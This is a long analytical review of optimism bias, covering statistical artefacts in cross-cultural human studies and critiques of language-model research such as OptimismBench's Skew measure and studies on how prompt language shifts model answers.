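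Small samples are another problem, and they affect both methods. A random sample of 100 people has a 44% chance of containing fewer than six future cancer patients and a 39% chance of containing more than six. With five such patients, the average on the direct question falls to −0.80, and the indirect method shows one percentage point of apparent optimism. Errors in the indirect score cancel out over many samples, but slightly more studies will err towards optimism than pessimism.

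The indirect method can also go wrong when people misjudge how common an event is. People tend to overestimate rare events, since errors on a scale that stops at zero have more room to go up than down. Suppose a disease affects 10% of people but everyone believes it affects 20%. A family history of the disease is present in 80% of those who will get it and 20% of those who won't, so 26% of all people have one. Using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, people with a family history put their own risk at 50% and the others put theirs at 5.9%. The average is

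$$0.26\times 50\%+0.74\times 5.9\%\approx 17.4\%$$

These people are too pessimistic about themselves. They put their own risk at 17.4% on average, but their average true risk is 10%. They look optimistic because their estimate is 2.6 points below the 20% they give for the average person. This apparent optimism is about as large as the gap between Joshi and Carter's Indian and English participants.

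Researchers can use rare good events to tell these artefacts from real optimism. Most people will never experience a rare good event, such as winning a national award, so the same arithmetic makes an unbiased group look pessimistic about it. A real optimist should still expect it to happen. Harris and colleagues asked 102 women at Cardiff University to compare their chances of 40 events with those of other students, on a scale from −5 to +5. Their list included more rare good events than Weinstein's.

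The students' ratings averaged −0.32 for bad events, the usual sign of optimism, but −0.46 for good events, a sign of pessimism. They rated themselves more likely than average to own a home, which they thought 72% of their fellow students would do, and less likely than average to earn more than £40,000 in their first job, which they thought 13% would do. How common the events seemed accounted for 58% of the variation in average ratings between events, and how desirable they were explained no additional variation. Across five studies, Harris and colleagues found no remaining optimism after controlling for the artefacts.

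The egocentric explanation predicts the same pattern. If it is correct, people are making a real error, though not out of wishful thinking. Harris and colleagues reply that some focus on oneself is reasonable. A non-smoker who says she is less likely than average to get lung cancer is right, because the average includes smokers. To establish egocentrism, researchers would have to show that people focus on themselves more than the evidence warrants.

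The objection is weaker against differences between countries, because an artefact that affects two countries equally can't create a gap between them. A gap could arise if people in one country thought the bad events were rarer, since rarer bad events make people look more optimistic. In Heine and Lehman's first study, Japanese students estimated the average student's risk of the bad events at 20%, and Canadian students estimated it at 25%. This should have made the Japanese students look more optimistic, but they looked less optimistic. The artefacts also can't easily explain why the Japanese students were pessimistic in the second study, because when bad events are rare, the artefacts make people look more optimistic.

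The results for good events are less secure. Canadians thought good events were more common than the Japanese did (53% against 43%), so part of the Canadians' greater optimism could be a statistical artefact. Canadians also felt more in control of both good and bad events. People who think their choices affect their risk have more reason to distinguish themselves from the average, and this strengthens the artefacts.

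Joshi and Carter's comparison has a similar weakness. The Indian participants put the frequency of bad events at 26%, compared with 36% for the English participants, which could explain some of the Indians' greater optimism. It is unlikely to explain all of it, however, because within the groups an event's frequency was related to optimism about bad events only among the better-off Indians.

### Hopeful people and wrong probabilities

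Large international surveys usually measure dispositional optimism, a general expectation that things will go well. Lopez, in *The International Pessimist Club Has Surprisingly Few Members*, describes an analysis of 2009 Gallup data from 142 countries. People imagined a ladder from 0 to 10, with their best possible life at the top, and said where they expected to stand in five years. The average answer was 6.70. According to the University of Kansas' *Optimism is universal, and so are the benefits, researcher says* (2013), the survey covered more than 150,000 people, and in every country but one, most people were hopeful.

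These answers contain no errors that a researcher could count. Someone who expects to rise from 3 to 5, a large improvement, scores lower than someone who expects to fall from 8 to 7, and either of them may be right.

For *International optimism*, Baranski, Sweeny and colleagues (2021) surveyed 15,185 people, most of them young women, in 61 countries. People were less optimistic on average in countries with higher income per person and more optimistic in countries with more inequality. People in a fast-growing economy may have good reason to expect their lives to improve, so this doesn't mean that people in poorer countries judge probabilities less accurately.

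People high in dispositional optimism don't reliably rate their risks as low. Kern de Castro, Lecuona and colleagues (2025), in *From Unrealistic to Functional Optimism in Illness Perception*, surveyed 7,254 people in ten countries during the first wave of COVID-19. Participants rated statements such as "I am always optimistic about the future" and reported how at risk of infection they felt. In the seven countries with comparable scores, more optimistic people did not feel less at risk, and they felt very slightly more at risk compared with others of their age and sex.

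India and Peru scored highest on optimism in that survey, and Spain and the United Kingdom scored lowest. Kern de Castro and colleagues left Portugal, France and Germany out of this ranking because participants there answered a different version of the questionnaire, whose items did not work the same way across countries. People in all ten countries took part through links shared on social media, so even the comparable scores may not represent each country's population.

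*Media intervention program for reducing unrealistic optimism bias* gives another reason to distinguish unrealistic optimism from optimism as a personality trait. The same person may be unrealistically optimistic about one event and pessimistic about another.

Another study of the first wave in Europe, *Are People Optimistically Biased about the Risk of COVID-19 Infection?*, did ask people to compare their risk with that of others. The share who thought they were less at risk ranged from 49% in Switzerland to 63% in Italy. But a majority can be right to think so, as in the lung cancer example, where 94% of people are less at risk than average. If a minority with many contacts faced most of the risk of infection, more than half the population would also be below average, and the size of that minority could differ between countries.

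### What a fair comparison needs

The strongest comparison would check people's estimates against what later happens to them, much as Muthukrishna and colleagues compared students' predicted ranks with their actual ones. Suppose graduates in one country estimate an 80% chance of finding a job within six months, and 75% of them find one. In another country, graduates estimate a 65% chance, and 50% find one. The first group sounds more hopeful, but the second is more biased because it overestimates its chances by 15 points rather than 5.

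Such checks work best for fairly common events that happen soon. Among 100 people who each have a 6% risk of an illness, chance alone could easily produce anything from 2 to 11 cases. A study of that size couldn't detect a two- or three-point difference in bias between countries, and researchers would have to wait decades for results on many illnesses.

When researchers can't wait, they can ask for both percentages as well as a direct comparison, and include good and bad events, with rare and common examples of each. A more optimistic population should give higher estimates for good events and lower ones for bad events, whether rare or common. Researchers also need to ask how common participants think each event is and what they know about their own risk, since both affect the size of the artefacts.

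Results also depend on whether people compare themselves with "the average student at your university", "people like you" or a sibling. People can also be too hopeful about others, and Kappes, Yan and colleagues (2026) study this tendency across cultures in *Cultural Differences in Vicarious Optimism*. If people in one country overestimate their own and others' prospects equally, their indirect score is zero even though all their estimates are too high.

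The results from Heine and Lehman and from Joshi and Carter show how people in four countries rated their prospects relative to those of their peers. Neither pair of researchers checked these estimates against later events, so we don't know whether the pessimistic Japanese students or the optimistic Canadians were closer to the truth about their own lives.

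## The view that the bias belongs to the model and not to the language

Studies of people in different countries can't easily separate a person's language from the rest of their upbringing. With a language model, researchers can change only the language by asking the same question in English and then in Korean. If the model's errors lean the same way both times, the simplest explanation is that training gave it one bias that applies in every language. OptimismBench (Cho and Koshiyama, July 2026) provides the most direct evidence for this view.

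### How OptimismBench works

Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios, ten each about academic life, business, everyday tasks, health habits, public policy and projects at work. In one, a student has attended most classes before a final exam, but some topics still feel unfamiliar. In another, a person has kept up a home exercise routine for two weeks, but their schedule sometimes changes. Sensible estimates could range from 20% to 80%. The scenarios include no statistics to calculate from and no dates, holidays or institutions specific to one region.

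One version of each scenario asks for the probability of the good outcome (the student passes the exam), and the other asks for the probability that it doesn't happen. The instructions tell the model to judge as an outside observer and to reply with a whole number from 0 to 100, followed by a sentence or two of reasoning. Most models answered each question ten times. Another way to write Skew, where $s^+$ is the stated chance of success and $s^-$ the stated chance of failure, is

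$$\mathrm{Skew}=s^+-(100-s^-)$$

If a model gives failure a 20% chance, it implies an 80% chance of success. Skew compares this implied chance with the chance of success the model stated, so Cho and Koshiyama read a positive score as optimism and a negative one as pessimism.

Fifteen control items state or fix the probability, such as the chance that a fair die shows more than 4, or of getting into a graduate programme that admits 25% of applicants. Every model had a Skew of about zero on these items. The models can therefore make the probabilities of opposite outcomes add up to 100% when they have a number to work from, so the departures in the 60 open scenarios are not arithmetic errors.

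In the main English comparison, 14 of 16 models had a positive Skew. The exceptions were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cho and Koshiyama left out answers of exactly 50, which they treated as refusals to judge, but including them changed no model's score by more than 1.3 points. They also compared base models with their chat versions and concluded that post-training determines the direction of the bias.

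### Scores in six languages

For the language comparison, 17 models received the scenarios and instructions in English, Korean, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic and Russian. These are the Skew scores for eight models and the averages for all 17.

| | English | Arabic | Chinese | Korean | Russian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | +9.6 | +15.0 | +20.1 | +15.6 | +17.0 | +15.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +13.1 | +12.4 | +7.2 | +10.3 | +15.4 | +13.6 |
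| Mistral Large | +12.2 | +11.5 | +9.1 | +11.5 | +9.8 | +10.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +10.0 | +11.2 | +11.5 | +9.0 | +10.3 | +11.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | +5.1 | +6.3 | +7.5 | +6.9 | +7.1 | +6.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.3 | −0.5 | −1.8 | −3.3 | −3.3 | −0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −5.1 | −5.7 | −6.9 | −4.2 | −5.4 | −5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.7 | −8.7 | −8.5 | −8.2 | −7.8 | −9.1 |
| Average of 17 models | +6.7 | +7.5 | +7.4 | +6.5 | +8.1 | +8.0 |

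Cho and Koshiyama report that different models' scores in the same language had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 7.2 points, while a single model's scores across languages had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points. They give the ratio as 4.7. In their abstract they call this a ratio of variances, but it is a ratio of standard deviations, and the ratio of variances would be its square, about 22. The scores in their table imply slightly different standard deviations, about 7.4 and 1.7 points, with a ratio of just over 4.

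Each of the 17 models also showed a bias in the same direction in all six languages. The average for each language varied little, from +6.5 in Korean to +8.1 in Russian. (The paper's text gives a range of +5.0 to +6.4, which doesn't match its table.) The averages are close partly because the models' scores moved in different directions between languages. Mistral Small had its highest score in Chinese, while Llama 3.3 had its lowest. If Chinese raised probabilities in general, both scores should have gone up.

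Sonnet 4.6 fits the view best. Its six scores range from −9.1 to −7.7, all within the 95% confidence interval for its English score (−9.5 to −6.0). Mistral Small fits it worst. It scored +9.6 in English and +20.1 in Chinese, and none of its five non-English scores falls within the interval for its English score (+6.6 to +12.6). For eight of the 17 models, the highest and lowest scores across languages differed by more than 5 points.

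Differences of this size could mislead a company that tests models only in English. Mistral Small scores closer to zero than Mistral Large in English but further from zero in the other five languages. In Chinese, its score is more than twice as high as Mistral Large's.

The ratio between the two spreads also depends on which models are compared. Nine of the 17 models scored above +9 in English. Among these nine, the spread is about 2.7 points between models and about 2.1 between languages. Selecting models with similar scores necessarily reduces the spread between models, but within this group the language still mattered almost as much as the model. The large ratio for the full set comes mainly from the gap between these nine models and the other eight.

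Cho and Koshiyama also argue that post-training reduces the size of the bias and its variation between languages together. They cite the four models furthest from zero, which had an average standard deviation of 2.7 points across languages, compared with 1.0 for the four most stable models. But they picked the second group for its stability, so some gap was inevitable.

### What Skew measures

Suppose the right probability of success in a scenario is $p$. Let $a$ be a model's tendency to overestimate whatever the question names, and let $v$ be a tilt towards good outcomes, which raises the estimate for success and lowers the estimate for failure. Then

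$$s^+=p+a+v \qquad\qquad s^-=100-p+a-v$$

and adding the two gives

$$\mathrm{Skew}=s^++s^--100=2a$$

The tilt towards good outcomes cancels out in Skew. An optimistic model and a pessimistic one get the same Skew if they overestimate whatever the question names by the same amount. On these assumptions, Skew measures a real judgment bias, but one unrelated to whether an outcome is good or bad.

In an example from Cho and Koshiyama, GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and, in the other version of the question, a 20% chance of not passing. They describe this pair, which has a skew of −8, as pessimistic. But the skew means only that the two answers add up to 8 points less than 100%. Splitting the shortfall equally gives a 76% chance of passing and a 24% chance of failing. Whether 76% is too hopeful depends on how many students like this one pass, and that is unknown because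 the student is invented.

Subtracting the two answers instead of adding them removes $a$ and keeps the tilt:

$$\frac{s^+-s^-}{2}=p-50+v$$

This quantity doesn't isolate $v$, since $p$ is unknown. But all the models judged the same scenarios, so $p$ is the same for each, and any difference between two models in this quantity is a difference in $v$. Cho and Koshiyama published six models' average answers to the two questions, from a pilot with five runs. The last column is half the difference between each model's two averages.

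| | Success | Failure | Skew | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | −0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | −2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | −3.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | −3.8 |

By Skew, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 are optimistic and Sonnet 4.6 is the only pessimistic model. By the last column, Sonnet is slightly more optimistic than either of them. The published figures have no margins of error for these averages, so the new order is uncertain. The small spread between the models is more notable than their order. The last column, and therefore $v$, varies by about 5 points between them, while $a$, which is half of Skew, varies by about 10. Most of the difference between these models seems to come from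 whether they tend to give high or low numbers.

Cho and Koshiyama notice part of this when they describe GPT-5.4-mini's score as inflation of both estimates rather than optimism about good outcomes, though they still count it among the optimistic models. They also say that Sonnet 4.6 underestimates opportunities but judges risks almost correctly, because its average estimate was well below 50% for success and close to 50% for failure. That assumes the correct average is 50% for both questions. If the true average chance of success in the 60 scenarios were 43.4%, Sonnet would be exactly right about success and 7.7 points too low on failure, which would make it optimistic.

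The cancellation may also explain why warnings had so little measured effect. Cho and Koshiyama told models that AI systems tend to overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked them to correct for it. They report that the bias survived, and take this as a sign that it lies deep in the model. But if a model responded by taking 10 points off its estimates for success and adding 10 to those for failure, the sum would stay the same and so would Skew, so the result doesn't show whether the warning worked.

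So far the tilt has had the same size in both questions. If it instead adds $v^+$ to the estimate for success and takes $v^-$ from the estimate for failure, then

$$\mathrm{Skew}=2a+v^+-v^-$$

Skew now reflects some of the tilt, but it can have the wrong sign. In the earlier start-up example, the model put the chance of success at 70% and the chance of failure at 15%. If the true chance of success is 70%, the model is right about success but understates the chance of failure by 15 points. This error is optimistic, yet Skew is −15. If the model had instead been right about failure and overstated success by 15 points, the error would also have been optimistic, but Skew would have been +15.

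As of August 2026, no one, including Cho and Koshiyama, had commented on the paper's discussion page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers.

The comparison between languages also misses differences in optimism. If a model's answers averaged 60% for success and 50% for failure in English, and 45% and 65% in Korean, its skew would be +10 in both languages, although its answers would be much more pessimistic in Korean. A gap like this, similar to the one Heine and Lehman found between Canadian and Japanese students, could exist in any of the 17 models without affecting the scores. The stable scores are good evidence that a model's tendency to overstate or understate whatever the question names stays mostly the same across languages, but they don't show whether its optimism does too.

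Publishing the average answers to both questions in each language would fill much of this gap. Since the scenarios are the same, a change in half the difference between the two averages from one language to another would suggest a change in $v$. This evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because a model that reads a scenario in Korean may assume the student is in Korea, where the real chance of passing could be different. Using scenarios with known outcomes would remove that doubt.

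Another approach is to copy the human studies more closely. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tests 20 models for 30 biases. Its optimism test compares the chances a model gives itself with those it gives somebody else, in both good and bad situations. Unlike Skew, this test therefore depends on whether the outcome is good or bad, although it is unclear what a model's own prospects are.

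### Positive words and hopeful forecasts

Models might also learn optimism from their training text. Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, collected about 10,000 common words in each of ten languages from sources such as books, news, social media and subtitles. Native speakers rated how each word made them feel, from 1 (saddest) to 9 (happiest), with 50 ratings per word. In all 24 collections of text, the median word scored above 5. Spanish words were the most positive and Chinese words the least, though the differences between languages were small.

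If this difference carried over into probability judgments, models would be most optimistic in Spanish and least optimistic in Chinese. But average Skew is slightly higher in Russian than in Spanish, and higher in Chinese than in English or Korean. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that models do not inherit the differences in positivity between languages.

The prediction failed, but it was about $v$. A model that was more hopeful in Spanish than in Chinese would add points to success and take them from failure, which would leave Skew unchanged. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether positive text makes models hopeful. The basis for the prediction was also weak. People rated single words, which is very different from judging whether a shop's new sales channel will make money, and the ranking depended partly on the source of the text. Dodds and colleagues found that books were less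 positive than tweets in Russian but more positive than tweets in English and German.

### Why opposite probabilities fail to add up

Models break the rule of complementarity, that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, even when neither outcome is good or bad. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) tested Gemma-2-9b, a small model from Google, on 1,728 questions about dice, such as the chance that eight rolls of a ten-sided die add up to more than 15. The model also estimated the chance of the opposite event, each time replying with only an intuitive number. The sum of the two estimates was off from 100% by 13 points on average. Optimism can't explain this error, because a high total was no better for anyone than a low one.

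Zhu and colleagues recorded the size of each miss but not its direction, so their average can't be compared directly with Skew. They also found that when both questions were in one prompt and the model could reason before answering, its answers were more accurate and came closer to adding up. OptimismBench puts the two questions in separate prompts, and its reply format puts the number before the reasoning. Part of a model's Skew may come from this format.

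Older tests suggest another cause. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) reports how four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, answered questions about the weather and world events. The chance of rain, plus the chance that it is cold but not rainy, should equal the chance that it is rainy or cold. The models broke rules like this in much the same way as people do. Zhu and Griffiths explain the errors with a theory of human judgment in which people combine what they know with a starting assumption that pulls each estimate towards 50%.

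A pull towards 50% can't produce Skew, because it raises the smaller of two opposite probabilities by as much as it lowers the larger. A pull towards some other number can. If a model gives weight $w$ to a default number $d$ and the rest to the right answer, then

$$s^+=(1-w)\,p+w\,d \qquad s^-=(1-w)(100-p)+w\,d$$

$$\mathrm{Skew}=2w\,(d-50)$$

Skew is +9 with a default of 65% and a weight of 0.3, which is close to GPT-5.4's English score. It is negative if the default is below 50%. Nobody has tested whether the models in OptimismBench have such defaults. If they do, that would help explain the stable scores, since a preference for certain numbers could easily carry over between languages.

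A normal Skew is also hard to define without a comparison group of people, and research on people gives no agreed figure. Windschitl (2000), in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity*, notes that people's estimates for two opposite events commonly add up to 100%. *The Relation Between Probability and Evidence Judgment* describes experiments with totals both above and below that. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* cites an earlier experiment in which the average total was 91.6%. That is a Skew of −8.4, almost the same as Sonnet 4.6's average across the six languages, but it would be weak evidence that the people in that experiment were pessimists. According to *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, it is not yet clear how reliably people's totals depart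 from 100% at all.

One earlier result gives reason to doubt that a model's answering habits always carry over from one language to another. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey states. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, classified passages from legal documents, first by choosing between two labels and then by answering yes or no. In English, the yes-or-no format made all five choose the negative answer more often, by 31% to 203%. Four of the five leaned towards "no" even when asked whether they disagreed, where "no" meant agreement. There was no consistent pattern in German or Polish. The change in the number of negative answers ranged from −24% to +220% in German and from −29% to +536% in Polish.

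The German and Polish questions came from different sets of documents than the English ones, so the material could be responsible for this apparent dependence on language. Saying "no" is also a different response from giving a number. OptimismBench tests the effect of language better because it used the same scenarios throughout.

### Other probability rules and other kinds of question

Cho and Koshiyama tested two more rules, using Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3 in ten languages. The first is that two things together can't be more likely than either one alone. Sonnet broke this rule 5% of the time in Japanese and never in the other languages. Gemini broke it 0% or 5% of the time in every language, and Haiku between 5% and 15%. Each language had only ten sets of questions, so a difference of 5 percentage points means very little.

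The second rule is that an estimate should rise as the evidence for an outcome gets stronger. Each test added evidence in four steps. The models' estimates moved the wrong way in roughly a third of comparisons, whatever the language. The rates were 26% to 34% for Haiku, 29% to 39% for Sonnet and 32% to 47% for Gemini. Gemini's rate was highest in Japanese and lowest in Chinese and Russian, but with 72 comparisons per language, chance alone could produce a range this wide.

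These results strengthen the case that a model makes similar errors in every language, because they don't depend on Skew, the tendency to give high or low numbers. Adding the same amount to every estimate doesn't change which of two is larger. The results don't measure optimism either.

The bias is much less stable across kinds of question. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked for recommendations instead of probabilities. Each model rated from 0 to 100 how strongly it would recommend acting and, separately, how strongly it would recommend not acting. Scored with the same formula, six of the seven models went from positive to negative, with scores between −13 and −70, while Mistral Large stayed positive at +5.5. When the models rated how significant the opportunities and the risks were, all seven scored between +16 and +42.

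Cho and Koshiyama read the first result as caution and the second as optimism. But two recommendations don't have to add up to 100 as two opposite probabilities do. A cautious adviser might give acting a 20 and not acting an 80, for a score of zero. Llama 3.3 scored −70, so its ratings for acting and not acting were both low, adding up to only about 30. Similarly, a model can reasonably rate both a venture's opportunities and its risks as very important, which would give it a high positive score. The pilot does show that a model's tendency to give high or low numbers can reverse with the task. Saying that the bias belongs to the model is therefore too simple, even if the language makes little difference.

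The subject of the question had some effect too. GPT-5.4-mini scored +9.4 on academic scenarios and +19.9 on health habits. In one breakdown of the variation in Skew, the model accounted for 39%, the scenario for 20% and the subject area for 1%. The remaining 40% was unexplained.

### Languages and models outside the comparison

All six languages in the main comparison are high-resource, so the results may not apply to languages with little training text. Cho and Koshiyama also had German, French, Hindi and Japanese versions of the scenarios, but they kept the instructions in English for these four and reported the scores separately. The scenarios may also have made the languages look more alike. They avoid local customs and institutions, which makes the translations easier to compare but removes much of the material that might lead a model to answer differently in Korean than in Spanish.

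Differences between the languages, however, could come from the translations. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge this and don't attribute the remaining differences within each model to the language itself.

Developers have since released successors to several of the models, and the newer ones may have less of this bias. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven of them in English, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each prompt contained records to reason from, such as an inspection log for a faulty pump, and the model estimated the probability of each possibility in a separate conversation. The median difference between the sum of these estimates and 100% was 2 percentage points or less for every model, and 0.3 points for Opus 5.5.

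These figures are not directly comparable with Skew's, because OptimismBench gives the models much less information and a median can be small even when a minority of questions have large errors. Some of the newer models did give contradictory answers when they had to infer something that wasn't in the records, such as whether a news source was careful. On those questions, Haiku 5.5 tended to overestimate when it answered directly, while Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to underestimate. Potash did not repeat the tests in other languages.

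## The view that a prompt's language brings its culture with it

People who speak two languages sometimes make different choices depending on which one they are using. Keysar, Hayakawa and An gave the best-known demonstration of this foreign-language effect in 2012. *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* describes their task, in which participants choose between two programmes against a disease that threatens to kill 600 people. One will save 200 people for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one, so on average it also saves 200.

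People tend to prefer the certain option when the problem describes outcomes in terms of lives saved. That preference shrinks or disappears when the problem describes the same outcomes in terms of deaths, so that the certain option means 400 people die. This is a framing effect, a change in choice caused by wording that should make no difference. Keysar and colleagues found that framing had less influence on people who did the task in a foreign language than on those who did it in their native one.

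*A Blind Spot in Research on Foreign Language Effects* cites a second study with the same result, and later research extended the effect to other decisions. But Vives, Aparici and Costa (2018), in *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making*, found no evidence across six studies that a foreign language changed two other errors. One was outcome bias, or judging a decision by how it turned out. The other was the representativeness heuristic, or judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case, which is much closer to a probability judgment than framing is.

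Researchers first thought that people feel less emotion in a foreign language and so think more calmly. According to *Why Should We Study the Foreign Language Effect*, people are sometimes less aroused in a foreign language, but in most studies this did not predict the change in their decisions. A more promising explanation is that a foreign language changes how people monitor their own thinking. Neither explanation involves culture, so a Korean speaker using English and an English speaker using Korean should both become less sensitive to framing, even though the two foreign languages are associated with different cultures.

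Other research on bilinguals fits the view better. Jia, Lam and Wang (2026), in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, cite a study in which Chinese-English bilinguals had more positive attitudes towards mental health issues when they read a scenario in English. Their answers moved towards the attitudes common among English speakers. Evidence on human overconfidence supports the view less, since Phillips and Wright found the same gap between British and Asian participants whether people answered in English or in their native languages.

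### GPT and ERNIE in two languages

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, make the strongest case that models' cultural tendencies change with the language of the prompt. They gave GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, the same psychological measures in English and Chinese. Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, reports that each model did every task 100 times in each language, starting afresh each time.

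Four tasks measured social orientation, meaning whether someone puts their own goals or the group's first. The models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group". They also chose between pairs of circles that overlapped a little or a lot, to show how close a person is to family, friends or colleagues. When prompted in Chinese, both models gave more group-centred answers and chose circles with more overlap.

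The other three tasks measured holistic and analytic thinking. In one, the models read about someone's behaviour and rated how far the person's character or the situation had caused it. They attributed the behaviour more to the situation when prompted in Chinese. In another, they judged arguments that were logically valid but had absurd conclusions, such as that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants and all things made of plants are healthy. They accepted these arguments as valid more often in English.

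The last task asked for probabilities, such as how likely two children who fight in kindergarten are to become lovers as adults. The models gave higher probabilities in Chinese, which Lu and colleagues interpret as a holistic expectation that things will change. But the models could also be more optimistic in Chinese, or more prone to overestimate the chance of whatever outcome a question names. Asking how likely a happy couple is to break up would help distinguish optimism from an expectation of change, because optimism would lower the estimate and an expectation of change would raise it.

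Lu and colleagues then tested whether the difference affects advice. They asked GPT to choose between two insurance slogans, quoted in MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds*. One was "Your future, your peace of mind. Our insurance." The other promised to protect "your family's future". GPT tended to choose the family slogan when prompted in Chinese and the individual one when prompted in English. It also gave more Chinese-style answers in English when told it was an average person born and living in China.

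Zhang and Lu told Dolan that the effects were "medium to large" by the standards of behavioural science. Those standards are hard to apply to models, because a difference is standardised by dividing it by the spread of the answers. In a study of people, that spread reflects how much people differ from one another, whereas here it reflects how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same question again. That variation may be very small, so a small shift can produce a large standardised difference.

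### The replication by Sun and Wang

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, object that Lu and colleagues tested only two models and used 4 to 12 items for most tasks. Asking a model the same four questions 100 times shows precisely how it answers those four, but gives little evidence of how it would answer others. Because Lu and colleagues didn't publish their exact prompts, Sun and Wang wrote new items of the same kind and gave them to eight newer models, four American and four Chinese, including GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5. These are the average effects of language across the eight models.

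| Task | Items | Chinese minus English | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a situation will improve (0 to 1) | 60 | +0.005 | 0.045 |
| Causes of behaviour (1 to 7) | 30 | +0.023 | 0.021 |
| Logical arguments (yes or no) | 30 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Future of a relationship (1 to 7) | 30 | −0.004 | −0.004 |

None of these differences is statistically reliable. The first task is the most relevant to optimism, because the answer is the probability of a good outcome, such as two people in a conflict getting on better over time. Switching from English to Chinese raised the average estimate by about half a percentage point. Adding a reminder that people often grow and change raised it by 16.5 points, so the task was sensitive enough to show a shift.

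This result fills part of the gap that OptimismBench left, because a single estimate of success reflects any tilt towards good outcomes, which Skew can miss. The estimate also reflects any tendency to overestimate whatever the question names, but this tendency differed little between the two languages in Cho and Koshiyama's data. Average Skew was only 0.7 points higher in Chinese than in English, which implies a difference of about 0.35 points in the tendency. If the difference was similar in Sun and Wang's models, their tilt towards good outcomes differed between the languages by well under one point on average. This figure is rough because the two studies used different models and scenarios.

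However, some features of Sun and Wang's prompts could have hidden real differences between languages. Their published example contains a sample answer of 0.7, which may have pulled estimates in both languages towards that number. The instructions also told models not to make assumptions about unstated details such as cultural background. In the task on the causes of behaviour, models had to answer as an average Chinese person in both languages. Lu and colleagues had already found that this kind of instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so a small difference between languages would be expected on that task.

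The averages also hide differences between models. On the future of relationships, GPT-4.1 rated the predicted development as 0.23 points more likely on the seven-point scale when prompted in Chinese, which matches the direction of the original result. But Kimi K2, a Chinese model, moved 0.30 points the other way. On the causes of behaviour, Qwen3 scored 0.57 points higher in Chinese, while GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5 scored about 0.18 points lower. Changing the language can clearly affect a model's answers, but a shared Chinese culture in the training text should push different models in the same direction.

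Sun and Wang sent their objections to *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original study. The journal replied that the objections neither clarified the study further nor challenged its conclusions enough. Zhang and Lu told Dolan, in an article published three months after the critique, that they expected similar patterns in other models but advised caution about generalising to them or to other versions. They also said that the models reproduce patterns in their training text and don't possess a culture as people do. That answers Sun and Wang's complaint about treating models as if they were people, but it doesn't explain the failure to find the same effects in newer models.

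### Pictures, pointing words and advice

In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with pictures as well as text. They used two American models (GPT-4o and the image generator DALL-E 3) and two from Baidu (ERNIE 4.5 and the image generator iRAG-1.0). Each model did its tasks 100 times in each language. For thinking style, the predictions from research on people and the models' average results were as follows:

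| Measure | Prediction for Chinese | Chinese prompts | English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in a landscape picture | More | 10.71 | 8.91 |
| Height of the horizon in the picture | Higher | 523 | 530 |
| Objects mentioned when describing a scene | More | 10.06 | 10.90 |
| Blaming an individual | Less | 4.68 | 4.74 |
| Blaming the group or situation | More | 3.05 | 2.93 |
| Pairing things by relationship, not category | More | 7.10 | 7.04 |

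The landscape result fits the view, with a standardised difference of 0.49. The two results on blame also go in the predicted direction, but the differences are about a tenth of a point or less. Horizon height and pairing show no reliable difference. In the scene descriptions, the models mentioned more objects in English, perhaps because they tend to write more in English. If so, counting objects in a description is a poor measure of cultural attention.

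In the pairing task, the models judged, for example, whether a seagull goes better with the sky or a dog. Language moved the two models' scores in opposite directions, so the overall result appears to show no effect. The cultural view predicts more pairing by relationship in Chinese, but the score for ERNIE, the Chinese model, fell from 6.78 in English to 5.30 in Chinese. Together with the overall averages, those figures imply that the score for GPT-4o, the American model, rose from about 7.3 in English to 8.9 in Chinese, as predicted.

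Hu and colleagues also asked the models how often they would ideally like to feel various emotions. Earlier surveys found that Americans value excitement more than Chinese people do, while Chinese people value calm more. The models rated both higher in English. The gap for calm was small in raw terms (4.93 in English and 4.72 in Chinese) but large when standardised (0.92). ERNIE gave calm the maximum score in all 100 English runs. Hu and colleagues attribute these uniformly positive answers to post-training, which may hide cultural differences that the models learned from text.

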